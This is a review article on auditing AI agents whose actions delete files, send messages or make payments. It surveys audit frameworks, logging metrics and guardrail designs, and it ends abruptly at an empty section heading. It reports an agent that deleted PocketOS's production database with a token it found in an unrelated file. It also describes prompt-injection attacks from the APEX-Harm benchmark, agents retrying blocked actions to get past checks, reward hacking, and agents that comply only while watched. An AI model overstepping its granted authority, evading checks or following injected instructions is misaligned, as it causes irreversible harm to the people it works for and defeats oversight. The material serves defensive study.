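# Auditing AI agents that delete files, send messages and make payments: the open research problems

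## What is an agent's side effect, and what does it mean to audit one?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that runs the model in a loop and lets it call tools. A tool is a function that reads from another system or changes it, for instance by searching the web or editing a file. A side effect is a change the agent makes outside the text it is working from, such as deleting a file, sending a message or making a payment. The agent acts on the authority of a principal, the person or organisation it works for, and often nobody approves each step. Auditing means establishing afterwards what the agent did, whether it broke a rule and who is responsible. The principal or somebody affected by the action may need an audit, and the auditor depends on the evidence that the software around the model recorded at the time.

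Most research on auditing agents dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it consists of preprints whose authors tested their own tools.

### How a model's output becomes a side effect

A language model produces text, which cannot delete a file or send an email by itself. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes how that text leads to an action. The developer writes a schema for each tool, giving its name and the arguments it takes, and the application sends these schemas to the model with the user's request. If the next step needs a tool, the model's output contains a structured block with the tool's name and arguments, such as the address and body of an email. Nothing in the world changes until the application reads the block and runs the operation. The application then adds the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model. This cycle repeats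 until the model responds without calling a tool.

In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) use the word harness for all the code that runs between model calls. The harness runs the tools, assembles each prompt, condenses the history when it grows too long, and reads and writes the agent's memory. Evidence of an action is also kept or lost there. Shah and Kathrotia distinguish four stores: the working context (essentially the current prompt), the session history (the full transcript of one run), persistent memory (which carries over between runs) and the environment (the files, web pages and applications the agent acts on). Deletions, emails and payments change the environment, so removing the corresponding turns from the prompt does not undo them.

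A transcript is evidence that the model requested an action and received a reply, but it doesn't establish whether the action took effect. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide includes a sample function called send_email that takes an address and a body, prints both, and returns the status "sent" without sending an email. A comment in the code warns the developer that the function is a stand-in for testing, but the model receives the same result that a working mail service might return. The opposite can also happen, when a mail server accepts a message but the connection fails before the confirmation reaches the harness.

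Some tools run outside the developer's application. Anthropic, for example, runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the application usually receives information about the operation only in the finished response. OpenAI also lets a model write a program that makes tool calls, though its *Programmatic Tool Calling* guide recommends direct calls for work that requires approval. Both arrangements change which software can record or stop the action.

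The kind of tool also affects how hard an agent's actions are to audit. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classifies 177,436 tools that developers published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to tools, as perception, reasoning or action tools. The share of usage going to action tools, estimated from downloads rather than actual calls, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer, which are harder to audit. A call to a tool that only sends cryptocurrency can be expected to contain an amount and a recipient, but a call to a tool that clicks a mouse may contain little more than a screen position, and what the click did depends on what was displayed there.

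An auditor also cannot tell how dangerous a tool is from its label alone. Under MCP, a developer can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but all such labels are only hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### Deletion, messages and payments compared

Side effects differ in how far they travel. The table sets out the usual position for three common kinds.

| | Deleted file or record | Sent message | Payment |
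|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the changed state | The principal, or a storage provider working for the principal | The sender's and the recipient's mail providers, and the recipient | Banks or payment companies; for cryptocurrency, a shared public ledger |
| Who may have seen it or relied on it | People and programs that needed the file | The recipient, and anyone who received a forwarded copy | The payee, who may have shipped goods or spent the money |
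| Who has the power to reverse it | Whoever controls a backup | Nobody, once someone has read it | The payee, or a bank where its rules allow; for cryptocurrency, in practice the payee |

A deletion often stays within the principal's own systems, and a good backup allows restoration, which returns the affected state exactly to what it was. Without a backup, the loss can be permanent. Stein cites agents in live use that deleted production databases. A message gives someone else a copy and the knowledge in it, so deleting the sender's copy does not undo it. The usual remedy for a payment is compensation, a second action such as a refund that offsets the first but leaves it on record. OpenAI lists issuing refunds among the things a tool might do, and a refund issued that way is itself a side effect that somebody may have to audit.

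The same division affects who has evidence. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that the deployer, the organisation that operates an agent and offers it to users, can generally see all of the agent's outputs, while a tool provider sees only those that concern its own service. A mail company or bank therefore knows little about the run, but it may hold a record that neither the agent nor its harness controls. A deletion on the principal's own disk may leave no such record.

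Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and found that 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate is rough. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions, such as financial trades, really took place. The sample also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls in a row, as coding agents do.

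### The email case

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, build their account of auditing around a constructed case. A company's agent looks up customer records and calls an outside service, then writes an email and sends it in the name of the operator, a human employee. A day later the person who received it complains that it gave away confidential information. The case raises three questions:

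- What happened?
- Did the system comply with policy?
- Who or what was responsible?

Nian and colleagues claim that these questions cannot be answered with confidence for most deployed agent systems. They examined only open-source projects, not commercial systems, so the claim goes somewhat beyond their evidence.

They separate three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system followed a rule and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is a property of the system, which must produce and preserve enough trustworthy evidence, called the audit record, to make this possible. Auditing is the process of using that record to reconstruct what happened, check it against the rules and assign responsibility. A company can have an auditable agent that nobody audits, or it can order an audit of an agent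 whose records are too thin to support any finding, in which case even a diligent auditor cannot establish accountability.

Monitoring and observability are related to auditing but have different purposes. Monitoring means analysing an agent's activity as it happens, and Chan and colleagues treat it as a separate measure from keeping activity logs. Engineers use "observability" for the traces and dashboards that show what is happening inside a running system. In the email case, a dashboard might show that a call to the mail tool succeeded at a certain time. An engineer looking for the cause of an outage may need no more than that. An auditor also needs to know what the email contained, where the customer data came from, who approved the message, and whether anyone could have edited the entry since. The same trace can serve both the engineer and the auditor if its designers included those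 fields and protected them.

### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues write the result of a defensible audit as a list of five items, V = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), each of which requires its own condition to hold.

| Slot | Condition | In the email case |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, the action | Action recoverability | The email that went out, with its recipient and content |
| *c*, the context | Lifecycle coverage | Earlier attempts, blocks, retries and approvals |
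| *ν*, the policy verdict | Policy checkability | Whether sending it complied with a stated rule |
| *r*, the responsible component or chain | Responsibility attribution | The path from the mail tool back through the agent to the operator |
| *σ*, the integrity guarantee | Evidence integrity | Whatever protects the record against later changes |

Context has its own slot because a log can be misleading even when each entry is correct. Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first version of the email. The agent then changed the content, and a human approved the second attempt. If the log holds only the database query and the final email, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the check.

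The policy verdict in the formula is either comply or violate. If the record lacks a field that a rule depends on, the check is undecidable and the verdict is left empty. Nian and colleagues consider only structural policies, meaning rules a machine can check from recorded fields, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Their framework does not yet cover rules that depend on meaning, such as a rule against revealing identifying information, even though the recipient's complaint in their own example is about what the email revealed. An auditor could establish that nobody approved the email and still be unable to decide mechanically whether it disclosed too much.

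Responsibility forms a chain because the component that carried out an action is often not the one that initiated it. Agent A may delegate a task to agent B, which uses a third-party skill (a packaged capability that an agent can load) that calls an outside service. If the log contains B's call but omits the delegation from A, an auditor can use it to trace the action back to B but not to A.

Four of the five conditions depend on the fifth, evidence integrity, because an auditor cannot rely on a description of the email, its context or its sender if somebody may have rewritten it. Action recoverability and lifecycle coverage together make policy checking possible. Accountability requires both policy checking and responsibility attribution, and an auditor may manage one without the other. They can find that the email broke a rule without knowing who caused it to be sent, or trace the whole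 chain of events that led to it without being able to decide whether it broke a rule.

Integrity here means only that nobody has altered, removed or reordered entries since the system wrote them. It does not guarantee completeness, which means that the system recorded every relevant action, so a log can have integrity and still omit the email. In this scheme, completeness falls under action recoverability and lifecycle coverage.

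Nian and colleagues also maintain that each condition can fail while the others hold. Because some conditions depend on others, how far that is true varies with the rule. If the retries are missing from the log, a ban on writing to outside addresses can still be checked, since that takes only one well-recorded action, but a rule that a human must review any message after a block cannot. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for the sufficiency of the five conditions is informal, and they have not yet carried out an audit that fills all five slots for a deployed system.

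### Six open problems, and one that is missing

The paper groups its open problems by when the work takes place. Detection inspects code and configuration before deployment (problems 1 and 2), enforcement intercepts actions during a run (3 and 4), and recovery uses whatever evidence survives after the run (5 and 6).

1. Can an analysis of the code predict, before deployment, which of the five conditions a system will support poorly?
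2. What is the minimum information about origin, version and permissions that a skill must carry when an agent selects it during a run, so that an auditor can assign responsibility later?
3. How can the intercepting software capture the full responsibility chain across several agents without requiring every framework to share one event format?
4. Which rules about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer, can a machine decide from the record, and how much more complex must the record become?
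5. How well does the reconstruction of missing evidence withstand an attacker who deliberately targets the signals it relies on, and what are its theoretical limits?
6. How can several parties, each holding part of the trace, reach a joint verdict when none of them holds all of it?

Neither this list nor the five conditions includes reversing the effect. Nian and colleagues discuss timeliness, interpretability and privacy as candidates for a sixth condition, but not reversal. The omission is consistent with their aim, since a verdict concerns the past and an auditor can reach a complete one about an email that nobody can unsend. But it leaves the principal with a fairly pressing practical question, which is whether the effect can be undone.

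The paper's use of "recover" can obscure this. The word refers to evidence recovery, which means reconstructing what happened from surviving traces. In the email case, the auditor retrieves the signed log, or pieces the run together from fragments if the log is incomplete, while the email remains in the recipient's mailbox. Shah and Kathrotia use the same word for rolling back files, memory and the agent's own history. They say an operator must establish after the fact, among other things, whether a recovery restored a safe state.

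## Why is a well-aligned model not enough?

A model is well aligned to the extent that what it tries to do matches what its developers and users want. Training models for this makes harmful actions rarer. Whether a harmful action does lasting damage also depends on things outside the model, such as the agent's permissions and the backups of the system it acts on. The deletion of a company's database in April 2026 is a useful case because both the company and its hosting provider published accounts of it.

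### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies to manage bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its production database, the live one its customers used, on a storage volume at the cloud hosting company Railway. On 24 April (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), a coding agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

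Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes the task as routine in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent found login credentials that did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume. For that it needed an API token, a string that a program sends to a service to prove it has permission. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete production volumes, which Crane says he did not know. The agent sent a single request naming the volume, and Railway's API carried it out without asking for confirmation. The whole thing took nine seconds. Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, so PocketOS lost access to those too.

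The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe, the payment company, kept billing some newer customers who were no longer in PocketOS's database.

Accounts differ on what PocketOS had asked the agent to do. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent had access to Railway for an infrastructure optimisation task and misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Crane's post mentions no such command. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that nobody told the agent to delete a database. Crane does not quote the original prompt, so outsiders cannot check its wording.

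The reports also disagree about how much of the data was recovered. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months, which was the situation when Crane first posted. On the Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed this, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer had all its data back. Crane's confirmation is probably stronger evidence than the company's, because he had publicly attacked Railway and contacted lawyers. Tom's Hardware found no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

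Crane and Cooper both say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. They must be counting from a later conversation, because Crane's first post says he alerted Cooper on social media within ten minutes and still had no answer about recovery after 30 hours. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" in case it loses a data centre, even for customers who have not set up backups. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion made the volume's own backups look unavailable on the dashboard, but he does not say which copy Railway used.

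### Dividing up the failure

The model made the first error. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent used a credential that PocketOS had created for something else. The agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, though its explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. A more careful model would have stopped and asked. But several other things also had to go wrong for the company to lose its database.

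| Part of the system | Its share of the failure | What would have prevented or limited the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Treated deletion as a fix for a credential problem, without checking what the volume held | Asking a human first |
| Harness (Cursor) | Let the command run | An approval step for commands that destroy data |
| Token | Gave access to everything in the account, and lay in a file the agent could read | A token that could only change domains |
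| API | Deleted the volume at once | The 48-hour delay that Railway's dashboard already had |
| Backups | Sat on the volume they were supposed to protect | A separate copy that the customer could see and restore |

The API's role is the easiest to isolate, because another customer had run into the same problem eleven days earlier, apparently without an agent. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes and deleting the wrong one through the same API call. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. This customer had good reason to protect the data and still deleted it, so a well-intentioned agent could have made the same mistake.

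Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been more limited. Crane writes that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab says that tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but that the process for creating one didn't make this choice obvious. They may both be partly right, because none of these limits restricts what the holder can do within that area. A token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete production data. Crane asked for tokens that were also limited by operation.

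Railway has since changed the API. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says that volumes deleted through the API now remain recoverable for 48 hours, and Abdelwahab says the company delays deletion of the backups too. The delay applies whether the caller is a person, a script or an agent, and it required no improvement to the model. However, an owner who notices after 48 hours is too late, and Railway's *Backups* page still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

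### Low error rates and large numbers of actions

Suppose an agent takes a wrong action once in every 10,000, and a company's agents take 30,000 actions a day. The company should expect 30,000 ÷ 10,000 = 3 wrong actions a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 1 − e^−3 ≈ 95%.

These rates are illustrative. If training made errors ten times rarer, the company would still expect 0.3 a day, or nine in a 30-day month, and the chance of at least one error on a given day would fall to about 26%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about one in three million actions.

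The independence assumption matters because copies of one model reading similar prompts may well make the same mistake together. If wrong actions came in batches of 30, the average would still be three a day, but a batch would arrive only about once in ten days. The daily chance of any error would fall to around 10%, but the company would face at least 30 wrong actions on a day when a batch arrived.

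Most wrong actions are also fixable. Anthropic roughly estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible. If errors were spread evenly over all actions, the company in the example would see an irreversible error about every six weeks. But errors may not be spread evenly, and the calculation counts a misdirected internal email the same as the loss of a production database.

These failures are best treated as failures of the whole system, mainly because alignment only lowers the rate at which an agent attempts bad actions. Whoever deploys the agent also needs to restrict what any one attempt can do, for example with a spending limit or a delay before deletion, and needs evidence of what happened, because agents take too many actions for anyone to review each one as it occurs.

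### Correct work, unauthorised actions

*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a company could notice a misbehaving agent by the quality of its work. It used 15 professional tasks from investment banking, law and management consulting, each set in a simulated workplace with email, chat, calendars and 115 to 328 files. The workplaces contained planted attacks, which were either instructions hidden in a document or message (prompt injection) or malicious scripts. The attacker could write to parts of the shared workspace but needed the agent's access or knowledge to do the damage, for instance to leak a confidential valuation. Twelve models each faced 180 versions of the tasks in the same harness.

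The researchers scored the work and the harm separately. A language model graded the deliverable against a rubric written by experts, while programmed rules decided 94% of the safety judgements, such as whether protected information had reached a folder the attacker could open. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced the best work, with an average score of 0.877 out of 1, and the attack succeeded in 33% of its runs. It must often have done good work in those runs too, because they would have to average at least about 0.63 even if every other run had scored 1. A manager who looked only at the valuation or the legal memo would miss many of the leaks.

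The success rate of attacks depended heavily on the model. Attacks succeeded in only 8% of runs against Claude Opus 5 and 20% against Sonnet 5. The rate also depended on the kind of attack. When the user asked the agent to run a script as part of its task, not knowing that an attacker had written or replaced it, the attack succeeded 73% to 84% of the time on average across models.

Every unauthorised action in APEX-Harm followed a planted attack, so its percentages don't estimate how often agents overstep without one, as the PocketOS agent did. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) proposes a benchmark with no attacker and no technical enforcement of the user's limits. It counts any action outside the scope the user granted as a failure, even if no harm follows.

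### Authority used and authority granted

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes harmful content from harmful action. A model can learn to refuse to write defamation or instructions for a crime because the harm can be judged from the text itself, but whether a deletion is harmful depends on who allowed it. In the paper's formal definition, auth(*a*) is the authority that an action *a* exercises, *A* is the authority that the user granted, and the action oversteps when auth(*a*) is not contained in *A*. The source of the instruction also matters, because an attacker may have inserted it into a web page or a tool's output.

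An action is aligned, in their sense, if it accomplishes what the user intended, stays within *A* and does not follow an attacker's instructions. A test that records only whether the model refused or complied can't measure whether the action stayed within *A*. An agent that tidies one folder with a tool limited to that folder gets the same score as one that uses a tool that can act on the whole account.

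The PocketOS case fits the definition closely. The agent's task authorized it to work on staging, but the token let it delete anything in the account. Railway's API could check only the token.

Li and Zhao conclude that training cannot make an agent's actions safe, and that software outside the model has to check each action against the authority granted. Their evidence comes largely from their own earlier studies. In one, a model trained to resist prompt injection carried out a planted request to delete a user's account, while the version without that training refused. The trained model complied with 78% of such attacks, apparently because the requests lacked the words it had learned to treat as suspicious. In another study, which involved no attacker, models kept to the least authority needed throughout in under 15% of requests. Broad tools often require fewer arguments than narrow ones,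 which makes them easier to call.

These results show that one kind of safety training can backfire and that current models try to use too much authority, but they don't rule out that other training could work. Li and Zhao's argument depends on the claim that the text the model reads doesn't specify what authority it was granted. Often the text specifies some of it, as when a user writes "work only in staging". Nothing in the PocketOS agent's task called for a deletion, and a competent human contractor with the same information would probably have asked first.

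Text in the prompt can't stop an action if the model gets it wrong. Developers often put security rules in instruction files, which the harness loads into the prompt. Shah and Kathrotia cite a 2026 study by T. Yan, *When 'Do Not' Is Not Deny*, which compared the security rules in such files with the controls built into the harness. Between 84% and 96% of the rules had no matching control. Those rules depend entirely on the model's compliance, though the study's figure doesn't measure how often agents break them. Crane's project had rules of this kind, and he now argues that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system.

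### What a system-level guarantee looks like

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives an example of a failure that no single agent causes. Two agents share a budget of $100,000. Agent A may spend $45,000 and agent B may spend $60,000, and each sees only its own part of the accounts. Either purchase alone fits the budget, but if both happen at the same moment, the agents overspend it by $5,000 even though each followed its rules.

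In Sterling's architecture, Agentic Redux, agents cannot change the shared state directly. They send proposed changes to a central component, the meta-agent, which has access to the whole state and checks each proposal against a list of invariants, statements that must always be true, such as "total spending is at most $100,000". If a proposal would break an invariant, the meta-agent rejects it. In the example, it would approve whichever purchase it checked first and reject the other. The check is an ordinary program, so it does not depend on a language model's judgment.

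Sterling proves two theorems about this design, using a mathematical model of programming languages called the typed lambda calculus.

- The first says that the invariants hold after every change, whatever the agents propose. A proposal may come from a hallucination, a faulty tool or a deliberate attack.
- The second says that the log faithfully records every decision of the meta-agent. Each decision produces exactly one entry, only the meta-agent can write to the log, and nobody can remove an entry. When it refuses a proposal, the entry names the invariant at stake.

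The intuition behind the first theorem is that if the starting state satisfies the rule, and the only component able to change the state refuses every change that would break the rule, then no sequence of proposals can break it. This holds whatever the model's error rate, so an agent that is wrong half the time would waste a lot of effort but could not exceed a spending limit enforced this way.

Sterling acknowledges that the theorems leave out a good deal. The system will enforce an invariant even if it is badly written. A cap on total spending does not stop a $45,000 payment to the wrong supplier. The proofs do not cover whether the harness correctly records outside signals, such as the identification number that an external body assigns to a software vulnerability. A human supervisor may approve a change that violates an invariant. Since real software has bugs that a proof about its design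 does not rule out, Sterling recommends a separate layer of monitoring around the agents.

The condition that would have mattered most at PocketOS is that only the meta-agent can change the state. An agent that finds a working token in a file and calls the hosting company directly bypasses the meta-agent. The guarantee would still hold for the state the meta-agent controls, but the database would be gone. Whoever holds the data therefore has to enforce some of the limits, as Railway does with its 48-hour delay.

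### Would better alignment, blocking or observability suffice?

Nian and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned model is impossible to audit in a system that keeps poor records. If a customer accuses a company's agent of leaking their data, the company needs evidence even when the agent did nothing wrong. As models improve, some people expect alignment to make auditing less important. APEX-Harm gives this view some support, since changing only the model cut the attack success rate from 33% to 8%. Nian and colleagues reply that many failures come from the deployment, where tools and outside services change, skills receive updates, people approve the wrong thing and agents hand work to one another. However, a sufficiently careful model might prevent some of these failures, for example by noticing that a tool had changed and stopping.

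Others would put the effort into blocking bad actions before they happen, which clearly helps the victim of an irreversible action more than an audit does. No audit would have returned Crane's bookings on that Saturday morning. But a blocking system enforces only the rules somebody gave it, so it will miss some bad actions. If a check stopped 99% of the three wrong actions a day in the earlier example, one would still get through roughly every month, and the company would need a record to find it and work out which rule was missing. Nian and colleagues add that a blocked action needs an explanation, and that when a human overrides a block, the record must show who did it. One system can also do both jobs. Aegis, the same research group's firewall for tool calls, writes a signed record of each decision it makes.

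Many companies already have observability tools, but Nian and colleagues compared existing work against their five conditions and concluded that these tools do not establish who was responsible or protect the record from alteration. Their comparison relies on a single survey of 17 tools, so particular products may do better. Still, the PocketOS case shows what an ordinary trace can miss. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API treated the agent's request exactly as it would have treated one from an automated deployment script. A dashboard at Railway could have shown a valid token and a successful deletion, but it would not normally have shown that PocketOS meant the token for domains or that the agent's task concerned staging.

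### What only the model can cover

The best argument for continuing to work on the model is that nobody can write a rule for every action in advance. The instruction that the PocketOS agent repeated afterwards prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, but did not mention storage volumes. A model with good judgement would apply the rule to storage volumes too, whereas a program that checked commands against a list of forbidden git operations would have let the request through.

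External enforcement has the same difficulty, because it can check an action against the agent's authority only if someone has stated that authority precisely. Li and Zhao list this as an open problem for open-ended tasks. "Get the staging server working again" might reasonably include restarting a service, editing a configuration file or deleting temporary data. A strict list of permitted actions would block useful work, and a generous one would let some harmful actions through. Li and Zhao's suggestion that external checks could justify removing defences from the model therefore seems premature.

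An agent can also fail without exceeding its permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of reward hacking, where an agent achieves a goal as measured but defeats the goal's purpose. An agent told to reduce the number of open customer complaints could close them all unread, and checking its credentials would not detect this because it used only the access it was supposed to have.

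The same survey finds that authorisation research and alignment research are mostly separate. Authorisation researchers assume that an agent will respect a control placed correctly outside it. Alignment researchers study agents that can reason about their constraints and may comply only while someone is watching. Neither group states which guarantees the other may rely on, and no shared evaluation yet tests agents that reason about the controls around them.

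## What must be recorded about each action?

An auditor can compare an agent's actions with what it was authorized to do only if the software recorded those actions in enough detail. In the email case, the log might lack the recipient's address, or it might include the whole email but omit the blocked first attempt. Nian and colleagues define four measures that distinguish these failures.

### Four measures of a record

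In their model, a run is a sequence of steps, each with a type, an input, an output, a time and a context, such as who called the tool and whether anybody approved the call. Whoever deploys the agent decides which steps matter for its policies. These would normally include tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals and handovers to other agents. Several entries in the record may each hold part of the same step. If the harness logs the time of an email and the mail server logs its recipient, the combined record contains both.

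Let *R* be the set of relevant steps in a run, and let *C* be those about which the record holds at least one field. If n() stands for the number of items in a set, the action coverage rate is

ACR = n(*C*) / n(*R*)

A step counts as covered even if its entry holds only the tool's name. Record fidelity therefore measures how much of each covered step survives. Let *N*(*s*) be the fields an auditor needs to reconstruct the outward effect of step *s*, and let *K*(*s*) be the fields the record keeps. Record fidelity is the average share of the needed fields that the record holds:

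RF = (1 / n(*C*)) × Σ n(*N*(*s*) ∩ *K*(*s*)) / n(*N*(*s*)), summed over every step *s* in *C*

The other two measures concern phases, which are stretches of consecutive steps of the same kind, such as looking up data or waiting for approval. A phase counts as observed if an auditor can infer from the record both that it happened and what kind of phase it was. If *P* is the set of all phases in the run and *O* the set of observed ones, lifecycle phase coverage is

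LPC = n(*O*) / n(*P*)

and the gap burden is the total length of the phases that are missing:

GB = Σ length(*p*), summed over every phase *p* in *P* that is not in *O*

The deployer can measure length in steps or in time, but has to use the same unit throughout.

### A worked example

The run below extends the email case with illustrative numbers. It has eleven steps, ten of them relevant to policy.

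| Phase | Steps | Relevant steps | Relevant steps in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Three database queries and a call to an outside service | 4 | 4 |
| Blocked attempt | A request to send an email, which a policy check blocks, and the refusal message returned to the agent | 1 | 0 |
| Drafting | Another database query, reading a template and saving a new draft | 3 | 3 |
| Approval | An employee approves the new email | 1 | 0 |
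| Sending | The agent sends the email | 1 | 1 |

The log covers eight of the ten relevant steps, so the action coverage rate is 8/10 = 0.8.

Suppose an auditor needs five fields for each step: the tool, the time, the caller, the arguments and the result. Of the eight entries, the two for the outside service and the final email contain all five fields, while the other six lack the arguments and the result. Record fidelity is then (6 × 3/5 + 2 × 5/5) / 8 = 0.7.

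Three of the five phases appear in the log, so lifecycle phase coverage is 0.6. The missing phases are the blocked attempt, which has two steps, and the approval, which has one. The gap burden is therefore 3, because it counts every step in a missing phase, including the refusal message, even though that message isn't a policy-relevant action.

This log shows a lookup, then drafting, then sending. From the log alone, the agent appears to have written an acceptable email on the first try and sent it without asking anyone.

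The measures come in pairs because each can miss something that the other shows. A log can cover every action yet have a fidelity near zero if each entry holds little more than a tool's name. A log with phase coverage of 0.9 might lack a phase of one step or a phase of 1,000 steps. Which gap is larger also depends on the unit. In the example, the blocked attempt is the larger gap in steps, but the approval is much larger in time if the employee took 20 minutes to approve the email.

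None of the four measures accounts for how important an action is. A log that lacked only the final email would have a coverage rate of 0.9, better than the log in the example, but would be useless for investigating the complaint. Fidelity would also stay at 0.7 if the two full entries belonged to database queries and the email's entry lacked its recipient. Nian and colleagues have the deployer set a minimum for each measure (a maximum for the gap burden) but offer no guidance on what the thresholds should be. A deployer could avoid part of the problem by calculating the measures separately for irreversible actions.

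Calculating these measures requires a list of what really happened. A developer has one in a test where the steps are known in advance, but an auditor investigating a complaint usually doesn't, and can't tell from the log alone what fraction of the actions were recorded. The measures are therefore more useful for deciding whether to trust a logging system before deployment than for judging one disputed run.

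### Retries, refusals and approvals

Nian and colleagues consider lifecycle coverage one of the conditions existing tools neglect most, because traces rarely show retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers as separate phases. Leaving out these phases can change the outcome of an audit.

Suppose a payment request times out and the harness sends it again. If the bank carries out both requests, the payee gets the money twice. If the log merges the two attempts into one successful call, nobody can see the duplicate until they compare the log with the bank statement.

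Records of blocked actions show what the agent tried before it succeeded. One blocked email followed by a corrected version suggests that the control worked, but a dozen blocked versions with slightly different wording suggest that the agent, or an attacker directing it, was looking for one that would get past the check.

An approval affects who is responsible for an action only if the log entry identifies what the person approved. If an agent edited an email after an employee approved it, an entry that reads only "approved" would wrongly suggest that the employee had accepted the final text.

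A missing phase is also hard to interpret. If a log contains no approval for an email, nobody may have approved it, or the software may have failed to record the approval. Lifecycle phase coverage can't be used to tell which happened, because its denominator includes only phases that took place. Nian and colleagues suggest that software may need to write a marker when each phase begins and ends, and they consider the ambiguity an open measurement problem.

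Start and end markers for each phase would resolve some cases. A start marker without an end marker indicates that something interrupted the phase or that later entries are missing. But a fault that loses a phase's steps may also lose both markers. The software could also write an entry when an expected phase does not occur, such as "no approval required under rule 4". The absence of any approval entry would then point to a fault. This works only for phases that the designer anticipated. For example, an agent that reaches a mail server by an unexpected route will not leave an entry recording that it skipped the usual route.

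### Where software can make the record

Software can record an action in the harness, at a gateway that checks tool calls before they run, or at the service that receives the request.

| | Harness | Gateway before execution | Receiving service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the record can contain | The user's request, the model's output, retries, permission decisions and the result returned to the agent | The full arguments, the policy decision and any human approval | What arrived and what the service did with it |
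| What it tends to lack | Effects inside a tool that the tool does not report | Calls that take another route | The user's request, local approvals and attempts blocked earlier |
| Who usually controls it | The agent's developer or operator | The operator, or a security team | The service provider |

The harness has the most context. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that separates what the model proposes from what the surrounding application allows. The harness checks each proposed action against the current permissions, asks the user for confirmation where necessary, and produces structured events and a replayable trace. Jin and colleagues claim no formal safety guarantees. Their comparison with other harnesses is qualitative, so it does not establish how completely the traces capture a run.

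A harness may accurately record a tool call but not its effect. If the agent runs a script called cleanup.sh, the log may contain the command but not the names of the files the script deleted. Tool descriptions don't reliably fill this gap, since they may omit capabilities or side effects. The framework in *ToolGuardian* (2026) therefore also examines a tool's source code and its behaviour in trial runs.

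*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a control that works below the level of the tool call. The agent first passes it the tool's description and the model response that led to the call. While the tool runs, AgentBouncer intercepts its network requests and its system calls (requests to the operating system, for instance to delete a file). It allows or denies each one and returns an explanation of some denials with the tool's output. AgentBouncer is designed to stop harmful actions, but software in the same position could also record which files a script deleted. The log would be long, and an auditor would need the accompanying tool call to make sense of it.

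A gateway receives each tool call before it runs, so it can record attempts that it blocks. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a gateway that logs every tool call and inspects each response before the agent receives it. In Microsoft's own benchmarks, checking the rules took under a millisecond per call for typical rule sets. But a gateway can log only the calls that pass through it, so a direct request to a service, like the PocketOS agent's request to Railway, could leave no entry there. An entry written when the gateway approves a call proves only that the call was allowed, so the software has to add the outcome later.

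The receiving service is better placed to record the outcome. In a hypothetical example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a firm's mail gateway, the server that every external email must pass through, computes a fingerprint of each attachment it delivers. The agent's log contains the recipient and a fingerprint of the file the agent meant to send. If both match the gateway's entry, an auditor knows which file went to whom without relying on the agent's log alone. The gateway would have no entry for an email that a policy check blocked inside the harness, because that email never reached it.

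These strengths are complementary, so operators should record important side effects in more than one place. The entries for each side effect need a shared identifier, since two emails sent to the same customer within a second may otherwise be hard to tell apart. Tallam (2026) proposes a design for this in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. One component decides whether an action may go ahead, controls on the network, identities, devices and data carry out the decision, and a single evidence record links the decision to what each control did. Tallam tested the core of the decision component but has not evaluated the full system with live agents.

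### What the Aegis tests measured

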